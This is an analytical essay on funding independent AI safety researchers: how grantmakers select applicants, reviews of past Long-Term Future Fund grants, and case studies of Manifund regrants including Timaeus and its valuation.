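Funders could share their reasons for rejecting applicants, and Lightcone Commons makes this easier by encouraging evaluators to show each other their assessments. But if one funder misjudges a good applicant and four others defer to it, applying to all five is little better than applying to one. One commenter in an online discussion about grantmaking was also uncomfortable with funders telling each other things they wouldn't tell the applicant. It seems better to share specific facts, such as an earlier grant that produced nothing, than an overall verdict, because the next funder can check the facts and might weigh them differently.

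Some applicants are also much better at persuading people than at research. Habryka lists "grifters" and "confidence games" among the hazards for philanthropists, and points out that applicants have a strong incentive to oversell themselves. This is easier without a measure of progress, because a confident person can explain away a failure for a long time. Interviews may make the problem worse, since they favor people who talk well. Funders can protect themselves by reading some of the applicant's finished work and asking for references from people who wouldn't benefit from the grant.

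### More applications than anyone can read carefully

ACX Grants, Scott Alexander's grants programme, funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025, or 6.4%. It supports many causes besides AI safety, so the rate for independent safety researchers may differ. Even a small programme can have a lot of applications to read. Spending three hours on each of the 654 would take 1,962 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

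Most funders therefore start with a quick read. If an evaluator spent 15 minutes on each of the 654 and then three hours on the best 100, the total would fall to about 464 hours. The evaluator would reject some good people in the first round, most likely those who write badly or whose ideas take longer to explain.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has a scheme that considers only people who have been nominated. This passes the first round of selection to the nominators, who may already know the candidates' work. It saves everyone time, including applicants who would have had almost no chance. But like regranting, it misses people who aren't already known in the field.

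### Evidence from medical research

Medical funders have studied their own selection methods much more than AI safety funders have. Their evidence suggests that experts often disagree about individual proposals but do better than guessing.

Pier, Brauer, Filut and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications, with several reviewers for each. The reviewers didn't agree on the quality of the applications, either in their scores or in their written comments, and the result seemed to depend more on who read an application than on what it proposed. Reviewers also differed in how they turned strengths and weaknesses into a score, so two people who saw similar flaws could give quite different scores.

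However, all 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the study shows that reviewers struggle to rank good proposals, not that they can't tell good ones from terrible ones. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers faced a similar task when they compared an application scored 2.4 with one scored 2.6, and an easier task when they desk-rejected applications.

Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, tested whether better reviewer scores predict better results, using more than 130,000 research grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) worse went with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-on patents. These differences remained after they accounted for the researchers' publication history, previous grants, career stage and institution, so the reviewers knew something that the applicants'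 CVs didn't show.

The two findings are compatible because a weak signal that is very hard to detect in 25 applications can be clear in 130,000. A panel's combined score is also more reliable than one reviewer's. But Li and Agha could study only funded projects, so they couldn't check whether the rejected ones would have done worse. And citations are a poor guide to the value of alignment research, because a group of researchers can cite each other's work on a question that turns out not to matter.

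A small fund probably has a harder job than the NIH, because its applicants usually have shorter records and its managers agree less about what a good result would look like. Suppose a project deserves a score of 2.9 and the threshold is 2.5, but each manager's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A single manager would wrongly reject the project 39% of the time. Averaging three independent scores would reduce this to 32%, and averaging nine would reduce it to 21%. For a $6,000 grant, the extra managers' time could easily cost more than the mistakes it prevents.

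## What have reviews of past grants found?

The most systematic public review of small AI safety grants is Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), which covers 23 grants. Sempere tried to find out what happened to the people and projects that the Long-Term Future Fund chose in November 2018 and April 2019. Medical research, by comparison, has a record of more than 130,000 grants that can be compared with reviewers' scores.

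### Twenty-three early grants

Every grantee had at least two years to produce something before the review. Sempere searched briefly for each one on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and contacted few of them. He hadn't seen the applications, so he worked from the fund's published reasons for each grant. He was aiming for about 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. He left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

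| Outcome | Grants | Money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,750 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,450 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | $26,667 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,667 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $47,983 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | $34,941 |

Eleven of the 23 grants did at least as well as expected. Sempere found very little about six others, so the true number could be as high as 17.

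| If the six unknown grants... | Share at or above expectation, by number | By money |
|---|---|---|
| all failed | 48% | 41% |
| are left out | 65% | 63% |
| all succeeded | 74% | 76% |

Sempere was at first inclined to count the unknown grants as failures. But when he followed up on some of them, he learned that the grantees had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. Depending on how the six unknown grants and the five he set aside turned out, between 39% and 79% of all 28 grants met expectations.

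Sempere himself wrote of "a 30 to 40% success rate", which is lower than nearly every figure in the table, and he didn't show how he got it. He may have counted only the grants that did better than expected, which were six of the 17 with a known outcome (35%). Or he may have meant the share of money, since 41% of it went to grants that clearly met expectations. People who quote his figure as the share of grants that worked are probably understating what he found.

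He was disappointed by the rate, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader thought the many good outcomes meant it was taking too little. The results can't settle this, because "more successful than expected" would include both a grant that slightly beat expectations and one that changed the whole field. Another reader wanted a separate category for extreme successes, and thought that Roam, a note-taking program, might belong in it.

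### What counted as success

When a reader asked whose expectations he meant, Sempere said he had judged each grant by whether the grantee achieved the purpose the fund gave, or something about as valuable if the plan had changed. A workshop that takes place as planned can therefore score as well as a research project that answers a hard question. No second reviewer rated the same grants independently, so nobody knows how often another person would have agreed with him.

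The grants also paid for many things besides research. One gave $50,000 to a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. The organiser told Sempere that the money had kept the centre going until 2020, when it became financially independent. It had since moved online, with 8 to 12 events a week and 100 to 120 registrations. Sempere judged the grant to be as successful as expected.

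Some grants had aims beyond research, and the quality of a grantee's research reveals little about whether those aims were met. According to *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions*, the fund gave money to the research organisation Ought partly to make Ought less dependent on two donors. An earlier grant to Ought was partly meant to show applicants what sort of organisation the fund liked.

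Sempere published his full reasoning for only two grants. The more informative example is $39,000 for Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI alignment. Sempere rated this grant more successful than expected. Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views when he got the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000, for a total of about 963,000. If the fund had paid him $39,000 in each of those years, each view would have cost about 8 cents (Sempere gives 7). Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, so the fund was only partly responsible for the results, but Sempere thought even 30 cents a view would be cheap.

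But the value of these cheap views depends on their effect. If one view in 100,000 brought a new researcher into AI safety, two years of funding would have produced nearly ten researchers, at about $8,000 each. At one in a million, it would have produced about one, for nearly $80,000. Sempere acknowledged that the effect on viewers mattered most and was hard to measure. Some of the growth might also have happened without the grant. One of the fund's managers wrote in 2024 that he knew of people who traced their decision to work on AI safety to these videos, which is some evidence in Miles's favour. The fund also gave Miles $121,575 for a year's salary in 2023, which shows that the managers still thought well of his work.

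### Experience and career changes

Sempere found that grantees who already had experience in the work they proposed did significantly better. Someone else involved in the project, who had read his private notes on each grant, had the same impression. This person stressed that having already done something valuable mattered, rather than seeming prestigious. They also thought that a regular reader of LessWrong and the EA Forum could have guessed most of the results from the list of grantees.

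Sempere's review gives almost no evidence about career-transition grants, which go to people without that experience, because he counted only one grant for learning new skills. Experienced people are more likely to have carried on without the money, so a grant can make a bigger difference to a newcomer even if the newcomer is less likely to succeed. For example, a grant might raise an experienced applicant's chance of finishing a useful project from 60% to 80%, and a newcomer's from zero to 30%.

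Sempere suggested that people often pursue an idea for free, show that they can do it, and only then get paid. He noted that this has tradeoffs. It presumably excludes people who can't afford to work unpaid for months, whom career-transition grants are meant to help.

In one very rough check of such grants, a participant in an online discussion spent at most about 20 minutes looking up some 18 people who had received early-career grants from the fund. At least 14 were doing work that seemed clearly relevant to AI safety or related causes, and the other four were hard to trace. Someone replied that this was to be expected, because grants go to the most persistent and accomplished applicants. If half of the 14 would have entered the field anyway, the grants changed the careers of seven of the 18, which would still be a good result for grants of this size. But nobody has checked how many would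 have entered the field without a grant.

### Giving What We Can's evaluation

Sempere looked for the results of past grants. Two years later, Giving What We Can, which advises donors, mostly examined how the fund made its decisions. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* summarises its work on six organisations that choose or recommend charities. Giving What We Can spent about ten working days on each, much of it on planning and correspondence.

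Giving What We Can concluded that the Long-Term Future Fund had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of use for more money. It also thought the managers should record their reasons better and answer applicants faster, and attributed both problems to the fund's struggle to keep up with rising applications. It knew of no clearly better option for donors who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risks, so it recommended the Long-Term Future Fund and planned to give it half the budget of Giving What We Can's own new fund for this cause.

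The other half was for a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which also advises wealthy donors. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, thought Longview's process needed less improvement than the Long-Term Future Fund's, but didn't conclude that its grants did more good. Longview made fewer and larger grants, mostly to established organisations, and could spend longer on each. The Long-Term Future Fund was more likely to support individuals and projects that would otherwise get no money. Townsend couldn't find a justifiable reason to prefer either fund.

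The evaluation could establish little about the grants' results. Townsend explains that experts in the field often disagree about whether a grant is good or bad, and that much of the work is too new to have a record. Giving What We Can also had conflicts of interest, limited access to information and little specialist knowledge. Its recommendation is therefore reasonable evidence that the managers were making sensible decisions in 2023, but weak evidence that their earlier grants had worked.

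Townsend was able to check the outcome of one older Longview grant. Longview had made concrete forecasts of what the grantee would achieve, and public information showed that the grantee had met or exceeded them. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers didn't make formal forecasts, so an outsider couldn't test their grants in the same way.

Donors can't assume that the 2023 recommendation applies to the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Giving What We Can explains in its guide to EA Funds that the new fund has new, full-time managers and a slightly different remit. It sees the old managers' decision to hand over about $1 million as a good sign, but will probably wait until early 2027 to evaluate the new fund, when there should be some grants to examine. EA Funds has promised to assess impact in its quarterly reports, but the first will come too soon for most of the new fund's research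 grants to have produced results.

### The $100,000 video game

In *Review of Past Grants*, Nicolae (2024) searched the public database of EA Funds grants and singled out one for criticism. In July 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund approved $100,000 for Lone Pine Games to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem, which is how to design an AI system that lets people switch it off. Nearly two years later, Nicolae could find no sign of the game. The company had released only a city-building game, in 2020, and had since abandoned it.

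Nicolae also doubted that the game would have been worth $100,000 if it had existed, since Miles had already explained the problem in two videos in 2017. Nicolae estimated that the same money could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives. The fund's managers couldn't have spent it that way, because donors had given it for the long-term future, but donors choosing between causes can reasonably make the comparison.

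The manager who led the evaluation agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect and said he probably wouldn't make it again. He pointed out that the fund had approved it when money was unusually plentiful, partly because of FTX, and good projects were hard to find. He added that most young software companies also produce very little, and that $100,000 pays for only two to five months of a good engineer's time at market rates. This is a fair defence of taking risks, but the point about plentiful money is weaker, because a fund with more money than good projects can save some for later, and this one was short within a year.

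One commenter distinguished two kinds of failure. Research can fail because the idea turns out to be wrong, and a fund that takes risks should expect this often. But someone paid to make videos or a game should nearly always produce something, even if few people watch or play it. If many such grantees deliver nothing, the fund is probably choosing people badly or failing to follow up.

Another manager said the fund checked on its grantees by having them sign an agreement and send a progress report every six months. He thought it might have been better to pay Lone Pine Games in stages, although agreeing on the criteria can double the time it takes to evaluate an application. He believed the company had put in the hours it promised, and he was reluctant to demand money back for poor results when nobody had defined good results in advance.

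The managers also disagreed about whether such a game could be worth funding. They discussed *Universal Paperclips*, a game in which an AI system turns everything into paperclips. It had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One manager thought it conveyed the ideas faithfully but didn't know of anyone who had gone to work on AI safety because of it, or of any other lasting effect. The manager who had approved the Lone Pine grant knew several people who had first met these ideas through the game, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000. An obscure piece of alignment theory will be even harder for a reviewer to value than a finished game with a large audience.

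Nicolae claimed to have found many other cases, some worse, including creators who made almost nothing and independent researchers who had published no papers. Nicolae didn't list these cases in the post or say how many grants were checked, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from it. A lack of papers is also weak evidence of failure, because many people in the field publish on forums instead. One of the managers asked for the list so he could compare it with the fund's internal progress reports.

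The dispute was partly about what donors should expect. Nicolae thought many donors assumed the fund was as rigorous as GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities. The fund's managers said plainly that it wasn't. One pointed out that GiveWell's average grant was over $5 million, more than 100 times the fund's average, so GiveWell could justify investigating each grant far more closely.

### Why nobody has reviewed the later grants

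The 23 grants Sempere reviewed are less than 3% of the more than 820 that the fund has made, and they come from its early years. The fund later made far more grants a year, and its managers changed. In *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, its former chair Asya Bergal wrote that she had no particular reason to think its decisions had got worse. Nobody outside the fund seems to have tested this. There doesn't appear to be a systematic public review of its grants from 2022 onwards, or a published survey of their recipients.

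The Long-Term Future Fund's announcement of its closure in 2026 included no assessment of results. The fund published notes on the outcomes of a few grants in *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, but these sometimes rely on what the grantees reported. For example, a master's student at Stanford wrote that his grant had given him more time. Funders have also described successes they selected, which can't show how the other grants went.

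The managers don't seem to have been hiding anything. In the discussion of the video game, one said the fund had commissioned some evaluation work but was unhappy with it, and that finding a better approach should probably be a priority for the next six months. Another said public retrospectives would be among the first things he did if he had more time. Early on, a manager had explained that the fund couldn't follow up on every grant, so he would look closely at people who applied again. This makes sense for deciding whom to fund next, but it misses grantees who didn't reapply because they had found good jobs or given up.

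Evaluation would take money from grants, but not a prohibitive amount. Another participant in the discussion guessed that a fund should spend 2% to 8% of its budget on evaluation, and doubted that funders would like the idea. The grants from January 2022 to April 2023 came to $12.16 million, so 2% would have been about $243,000. At an assumed $100 an hour, this would pay for more than seven hours on each of the 327 grants. The fund would have had to give up six or seven average-sized grants. The review would have been worth its cost if it made the next $12 million of grants 2% more valuable.

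Privacy is a harder problem. Sempere shared his notes on individual grants with some of the fund's managers but didn't publish them. He worried that a bad review would hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, and that his mistakes would hurt them more. One grantee from 2019 offered to let him publish the notes on their grant, but others might not. Bergal and colleagues report that the 52 grantees who later asked the fund not to publish reports had received $1.41 million in total. A reviewer could still publish totals, as Sempere did, but readers would have to trust judgements they couldn't check.

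Few people have much reason to review past grants. A review mostly helps other funders and future donors, so the fund that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. A fund that is about to close has no later grants to improve. Independent reviewers may also hesitate to criticise people who could one day decide on their own applications. After Sempere's review, the head of EA Funds suggested paying $2,000 for any evaluation that readers of the EA Forum rated highly enough, whatever it concluded. This might have rewarded criticism, but $2,000 would cover only 20 hours of work at $100 an hour, and readers might rate an entertaining attack above a careful evaluation.

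Existing reviews are easy to miss. One critic searched in 2022 and concluded that EA Funds had never published an assessment of its past grants. They learned of Sempere's review only when someone mentioned it in the 2024 discussion. They then suggested that outsiders could skip the smallest grants and run quick checks on the rest, such as whether the project took place. Someone else proposed sending grantees a short form listing the goals from their applications, to report how far they had met each one, and checking a random sample of the answers to encourage honesty.

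In a discussion called *Do the LTFF fund managers make forecasts about potential outcomes of grants?*, one manager wanted to know whether the fund should look for agreement among managers or support anything that one manager was excited about. A reviewer could use the fund's records to compare grants on which the managers' scores differed widely with grants on which they agreed. If the disputed grants produced more of the big successes, other funds would have a good reason to let one enthusiastic evaluator decide.

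## Which grants led to work that others used?

Nobody has systematically followed up the later grants, so the best evidence on research results comes from tracing individual grants. In four well-known cases, grants totaling about $213,000 paid for a mathematical theory, tools for studying language models, the start of a research group, and five weeks of work on AI consciousness.

### John Wentworth's natural abstractions

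In April 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave John Wentworth $35,000 to develop tools for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of the detail. For example, nobody could track every molecule in a box of gas, but the gas's temperature, pressure and volume are enough to predict most of its effect on its surroundings. The hypothesis is that the world's structure makes some summaries more useful than others, so people and AI systems that learn about it will tend to arrive at the same ones.

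If this is true, an advanced AI system may already contain something close to our concepts, and its developers would need to find the right ones and direct the system towards them. If it's false, the system might use concepts that no human could translate, and alignment would be much harder.

Evan Hubinger, then a guest manager at the fund, explained Wentworth's grant in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021). He was excited about the topic but didn't expect Wentworth's analysis to change his mind much about whether alignment would be easy. He would have supported Wentworth even if he had found the project dull, because he thought researchers with a good record should get "a sort of tenure". The fund was mostly paying for Wentworth's time, though the grant named a project. Four of the six managers gave the application the highest possible score.

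The best-known results that followed were theorems rather than the testing tools. In an early one, Wentworth argued that when information passes through a long chain of noisy steps, as in the game of telephone, each piece either survives perfectly or disappears in the limit. Distant parts of a system can therefore contain only a limited summary of each other, which is roughly what the hypothesis requires.

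Wentworth and David Lorell later defined a "natural latent", a summary that meets two conditions. Suppose someone rolls a biased die 2,000 times and splits the results in half. The die's bias meets the first condition because anyone who knows it learns nothing more about one half by looking at the other. It approximately meets the second because either half alone is enough to estimate the bias quite accurately. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if two agents make the same predictions and one of them uses a natural latent, that latent can be worked out from any summary the other uses that meets the first condition. This gives a precise sense in which one mind's concepts could be translated into another's.

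Other researchers took the theory seriously enough to criticise it in detail. In 2023 Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan set out its main claims and argued that the proofs covered much less than the full hypothesis and that there was little experimental evidence for it. Evidence that separately trained neural networks learn similar representations has grown since then, but much of it comes from mainstream machine learning and draws little on Wentworth's theory.

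Wentworth and Lorell were still extending the theory in 2025. Resolution, a large alignment organisation launched in 2026, includes agent foundations, Wentworth's area, among its interests. It expects that some of the area's deep ideas could be combined with methods for today's language models, but it doesn't single out natural abstractions. No AI company appears to have used the theory to make a system safer. So the grant supported work that a small group of theorists read and argued about, and the work's practical value is still unknown.

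Wentworth would probably have done much of this work anyway. According to *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, he had researched agency before he quit his job. The $35,000 was less than 40% of the income he expected for 2021. Without it, he might have had to take paid work for a few months or find another donor. The fund helped a productive researcher continue, and deserves part of the credit for several years of work.

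### Joseph Bloom, Neuronpedia and sparse autoencoders

In July 2023, two of Manifund's regrantors, Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom and $2,500 to Neuronpedia. Bloom had been an independent researcher for six months, and the grant paid for another six, at about $4,200 a month. Neuronpedia began as an idea for a game, and the $2,500 was its first funding.

Both became known for their work on sparse autoencoders, a method for finding out what a language model represents internally. A model turns each piece of text into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which each layer then changes. A single number rarely has a clear meaning. It might be high for both legal documents and recipes, because the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers.

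A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. Call the original list *x*, the longer list *f*, and the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild the original from the longer list *x′*. In the basic version, training tries to minimise

(squared difference between *x* and *x′*) + *k* × (sum of the entries in *f*).

The first part penalises the autoencoder for losing information, and the second for using many entries at once. The researcher chooses *k* to balance the two. If training goes well, many entries correspond to something a person can recognise, such as French text or a mistake in code.

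The papers that made this method popular for language models came out in September and October 2023, after both grants, so the regrantors can't have been counting on the surge of research that made the two projects useful. According to Manifund, Bloom used his grant to release SAE Lens, a software library for sparse autoencoders, and to work with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for DeepMind's open models. Neuronpedia dropped the game and built open-source tools for exploring what models have learned.

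Manifund reports that DeepMind and Anthropic both use Neuronpedia's tools. This is the grantmaker's own claim, but some of the use is public. For example, when Anthropic released software in 2025 for tracing how a model reaches an answer, researchers could view the results on Neuronpedia.

Wide use of a tool doesn't show that the method behind it works well. In March 2025, Neel Nanda's team at DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts than a much simpler method trained directly on the model's activations. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still thought they could help people explore what an unfamiliar model has learned. Public tools make such tests easier, so SAE Lens and Neuronpedia could be valuable even if they mainly help researchers find the method's limits sooner.

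Nanda still thought the software was worth maintaining, and in August 2025 he granted $7,000 to SAE Lens and related projects, according to a list of grants from Manifund. Two years after the first grants, part of the upkeep still depended on a small donation from an individual's budget, even though large companies used this group's tools.

Without these grants, researchers would still have had other tools. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and several academics released their own libraries for training sparse autoencoders. The field would probably have lost some time to duplicated work and incompatible formats. The effect on Bloom's career is harder to estimate. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, but he had already spent six months on independent research and might well have reached that position another way.

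### Timaeus's six-month trial

The research group Timaeus began with a 2023 proposal on Manifund. Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden asked for six months' funding to find out whether a new research agenda, which they called developmental interpretability, was viable. Most research on the inner workings of neural networks looks at finished models, but this team wanted to watch structure form during training. They expected much of that structure to appear in phase transitions, fairly abrupt changes in how a network computes its answers.

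The idea relies on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics. A network can usually reach almost the same error with many different parameter settings. As *e* gets smaller, the volume of settings whose error is within *e* of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to *e* to the power of λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. Halving *e* cuts the volume by a factor of about a thousand when λ is 10, and about a million billion when λ is 50. A solution with a low λ is simpler, in the sense that its parameters don't have to be set so precisely.

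For an idealised learner, the theory predicts a tradeoff between accuracy and simplicity. After *n* training examples, the learner favours whichever solution has the lower value of

*nL* + λ log *n*,

where *L* is the average error. Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.12 and a λ of 10, and a complicated one has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 50. With 1,000 examples, the complicated solution gains 20 from its greater accuracy but loses about 276 for its complexity, so the simple one wins. The complicated one takes over at about 20,000 examples. An observer would see the learner switch fairly suddenly from one solution to the other.

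Real networks don't learn in quite this idealised way, so researchers had to test whether the theory predicts their behaviour. Four regrantors gave $143,200 for this work in 2023, including one donation of $100,000, about 70% of the total. Richardson notes in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* that Hubinger, one of the four, had previously mentored Hoogland.

Hoogland's reports on Manifund make it possible to compare the plan with the results. The team completed and published both of the specific studies it had proposed, one on small artificial networks and one on how language models learn to continue a repeated pattern. It had also planned to sort a network's parameters by their role in each transition, and hadn't done so when it reported. Hoogland called the project a "major success" because the theory's main predictions had held up in several settings, but said that the next step was to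 show it could help with alignment. In an interview, Filan (2024), in *38.2*, an episode of his podcast on AI safety research, discussed how Hoogland had then used a refined version of the learning coefficient to find a previously unknown circuit in language models. (A circuit is a group of components that together carry out some task.)

A second project went less smoothly. In 2024 Timaeus asked for $670,000 for four studies and received $80,680 through Manifund, though other funders later covered the remaining costs. Hoogland closed the project in August 2026 with a candid account of the results. The team never built the detector it had proposed for hidden backdoors, though someone else succeeded with a closely related method. It also dropped a study of a technique for getting around models' safety training. The other two studies changed and fed into later papers, one of which a leading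 machine-learning conference accepted in 2026. Other researchers independently arrived at some of the team's ideas for testing models, which Hoogland says reduced the value of that work.

Timaeus then joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to form Resolution, which originally launched as Sequent. Four of Resolution's seven founders came from Timaeus. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that the funder has committed $108 million, and that the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) confirms the total and describes the grant as the funder's largest ever for AI safety. By August, Resolution had nearly 30 staff, according to a notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

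The merger is good evidence that experienced researchers think Timaeus's work is worth continuing. But Resolution compares singular learning theory to finding the right knobs to turn during training without knowing what to set them to. It also writes that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory, a category that includes Timaeus, has yet affected how companies train the most advanced models.

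Timaeus would probably have existed without the regrants. When the team applied to Manifund it had no other money, but it had also applied to another programme and to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave it $455,000 later that autumn. Hoogland told Manifund that the first grant let the team start "months earlier", and Richardson also estimates that it saved months. If four people each started three months sooner, the immediate gain was one person-year of research. The grant was worth much more than that only if the early start also changed what happened later, for example by producing the results that persuaded a bigger funder.

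### Robert Long's five weeks

In October 2023, Joel Becker granted Robert Long $7,200, or $1,440 a week. Long studies whether AI systems could be conscious and whether their interests might matter morally. Manifund quotes Becker's reasons, which were mostly about how absurd the situation seemed. Becker regarded Long as one of the world's leading experts on the question, and Long thought AI consciousness might be fairly close. Long had experiments nearly ready and needed little beyond a desk and access to models, but he wasn't sure whether he should ask for the money.

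About a year later Long founded Eleos AI, a research organisation that works on the welfare of AI systems. Manifund reports that Eleos has raised more than $2 million and carried out the first welfare evaluation that a developer had officially commissioned for a leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published findings from the evaluation when it released the model in 2025. Eleos warned that a model's statements about its own experiences are weak evidence, because training shapes what a model says about itself.

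Becker's grant was unusually well targeted, since it was cheap and Long would otherwise have spent those weeks applying for jobs. But Long was already an established researcher who, two months earlier, had helped lead a widely read report on how to assess AI systems for consciousness. The grant also covered only five weeks, about a tenth of the time between the grant and the founding of Eleos, and many other things could have influenced his decision. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch" in his final report, which is evidence that it mattered to him, though grantees rarely tell a funder that its money made no difference.

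The case also stretches the usual definition of AI safety research. Long mainly asks whether people might harm AI systems, whereas most safety research is about preventing AI systems from harming people. A donor who cares only about harm to people should give this grant less weight.

### Did one grant repay the whole programme?

Manifund argues that the 2023 grant to Timaeus has already justified every regrant it has ever made. The argument treats a nonprofit as though it were a start-up company and its donors as though they owned shares. It has four steps:

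1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, of which Manifund's regrantors gave $143,000.
2. Resolution received $160 million in 2026. Timaeus supplied about half of the founding team, but Manifund credits it with only 20% of the money, or $32 million, to be conservative.
3. $32 million is 53 times $599,700.
4. The regrantors' stake has therefore grown from $143,000 to $7.6 million, which is more than the $5.2 million that the whole programme had cost.

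Manifund says it assumes that all donations in a year count as one funding round and that the organisation sells the same share of itself every year. The second assumption causes a problem, because earlier investors own a smaller part of a start-up each time it sells new shares. Timaeus raised money again in 2024, 2025 and 2026. If it had sold 20% of itself each time, the 2023 donors would have kept 51% of their stake (0.8 to the power of 3), and the return would fall from 53 times to 27. Selling more than about 12% a year would bring the value of Manifund's stake below $5.2 million.

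The table gives the result under several other assumptions. Each row changes only what it mentions.

| Assumption | Return | Value of the $143,000 stake |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's own | 53 times | $7.6 million |
| Timaeus gets credit for 50% of Resolution's grant | 133 times | $19.1 million |
| Timaeus gets credit for 10% | 27 times | $3.8 million |
| Only the $108 million that is already firm | 36 times | $5.15 million |
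| 20% dilution in each of three later years | 27 times | $3.9 million |
| Only the firm money, with that dilution | 18 times | $2.6 million |
| Timaeus's $3.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, instead of Resolution's grant | 6 times | $0.8 million |

Without the conditional $52 million, the stake is worth slightly less than the programme cost. The last row is perhaps the most informative, because it uses the last year in which Timaeus raised money on its own. Manifund lists two grants for that year, of $2 million and $1.5 million, and Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* records one to Timaeus of $1,557,000. A sixfold increase in two years is impressive, but nearly all of the 53-fold return comes from the merger.

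That makes the 20% very important, but nobody knows the right figure. Manifund acknowledges that Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, may deserve much of the credit. He was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute and earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Coefficient Giving's description of the grant mentions Irving but not Timaeus. One sentence in an announcement doesn't show how a funder reached its decision, but Irving might have raised a similar sum with different partners.

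Far more money also became available. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. An organisation that only kept its share of that budget would have grown about sixfold. The regrantors' apparent good judgement is therefore partly the result of growth across most of the field.

The main problem is that money raised is a cost and shows only what funders think, and better numbers wouldn't fix this. If Resolution spends $160 million and learns nothing, Manifund's method would still credit Timaeus's first funders with a very successful grant. Resolution says that all of its research bets could fail.

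The method also gives odd results for people who work alone. If Wentworth proved something tomorrow that made advanced AI much safer, and kept living on $90,000 a year, the return on his 2021 grant would be about one. Long's $7,200 grant could look like the best of all because Eleos has raised nearly 280 times as much, though that ratio is high largely because the grant was so small. A funder who used this measure to choose grantees would favour people who want to build large organisations and would have no reason to support a theorist who never plans to hire anyone.

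### Six successes out of 201 projects

Three of the four cases come from a list that Manifund published to raise money for its 2026 programme. The list includes six of the 201 projects the programme had backed. To help choose the six, Manifund asked Anthropic's Claude to rank its past grants, then used Claude's top five and the one it ranked eighth.

Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the value of a hits-based programme, which is right in principle. If one grant did more good than the whole programme cost, it wouldn't matter that someone picked it out afterwards, or that the other 200 projects did nothing. But the success would have to be valuable in itself and the grant would have to have caused it, and the Timaeus calculation doesn't establish either.

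The list is also poor evidence about how the next grants will go. If every project had a 3% chance of succeeding and the regrantors could not predict which ones would, a programme with 201 projects would still produce about six successes on average, and could describe them just as favourably. To judge whether the regrantors choose well, one would need to know what happened to the other 195 projects, and preferably to similar projects that they turned down.

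Very little of the money on the list went to independent researchers:

| Success | Amount | What the recipient was at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | $335,000 | An organisation with eight people |
| A test of AI models' hazardous knowledge | $190,000 | A project by a PhD student and an undergraduate |
| Timaeus | $143,000 | A team of four |
| ChinaTalk | $38,000 | A part-time media outlet |
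| Joseph Bloom and Neuronpedia | $27,500 | An independent researcher and a new software project |
| Robert Long | $7,200 | An independent researcher |

Bloom and Long together received $32,200, about 4% of the total. The rest went mostly to groups and one news outlet, so the list is weak evidence for paying people to work alone. Those other grants may still have been excellent. The $190,000 grant paid for consultants to help write about 3,600 questions on dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, and Manifund says the result became the standard test for researchers who try to remove such knowledge from models. ChinaTalk now has five full-time staff.

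### What these grantees had in common

The four cases show that small grants can reach people who go on to produce work that others use, and can do so before larger funders are ready. They are much less informative about newcomers. Wentworth had published a lot of research on abstraction, and Long was a recognised expert. Hoogland's team had already run a summit for about 140 people online and 40 in person. Bloom had the shortest record of the four, but even he had been working independently for half a year. These records fit Nuño Sempere's impression that experienced grantees did better, and they make it more likely that several of the four would have succeeded without these grants.

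The grantees also departed from their plans. Wentworth proposed tools but produced theorems, Neuronpedia abandoned its game, and Timaeus dropped or changed all four of its 2024 studies. Such changes are easy to approve of when the grantee later succeeds, but a grantee whose work lacks direction can describe them in the same way.

Only Wentworth continued for years as a self-directed researcher on grants. Bloom joined a government institute, Long founded an organisation, and Hoogland became a co-founder of another with nine-figure funding. These three worked with colleagues on most of what others now use from them, and with companies or governments on some of it. Their independent research lasted from a few weeks to about a year.

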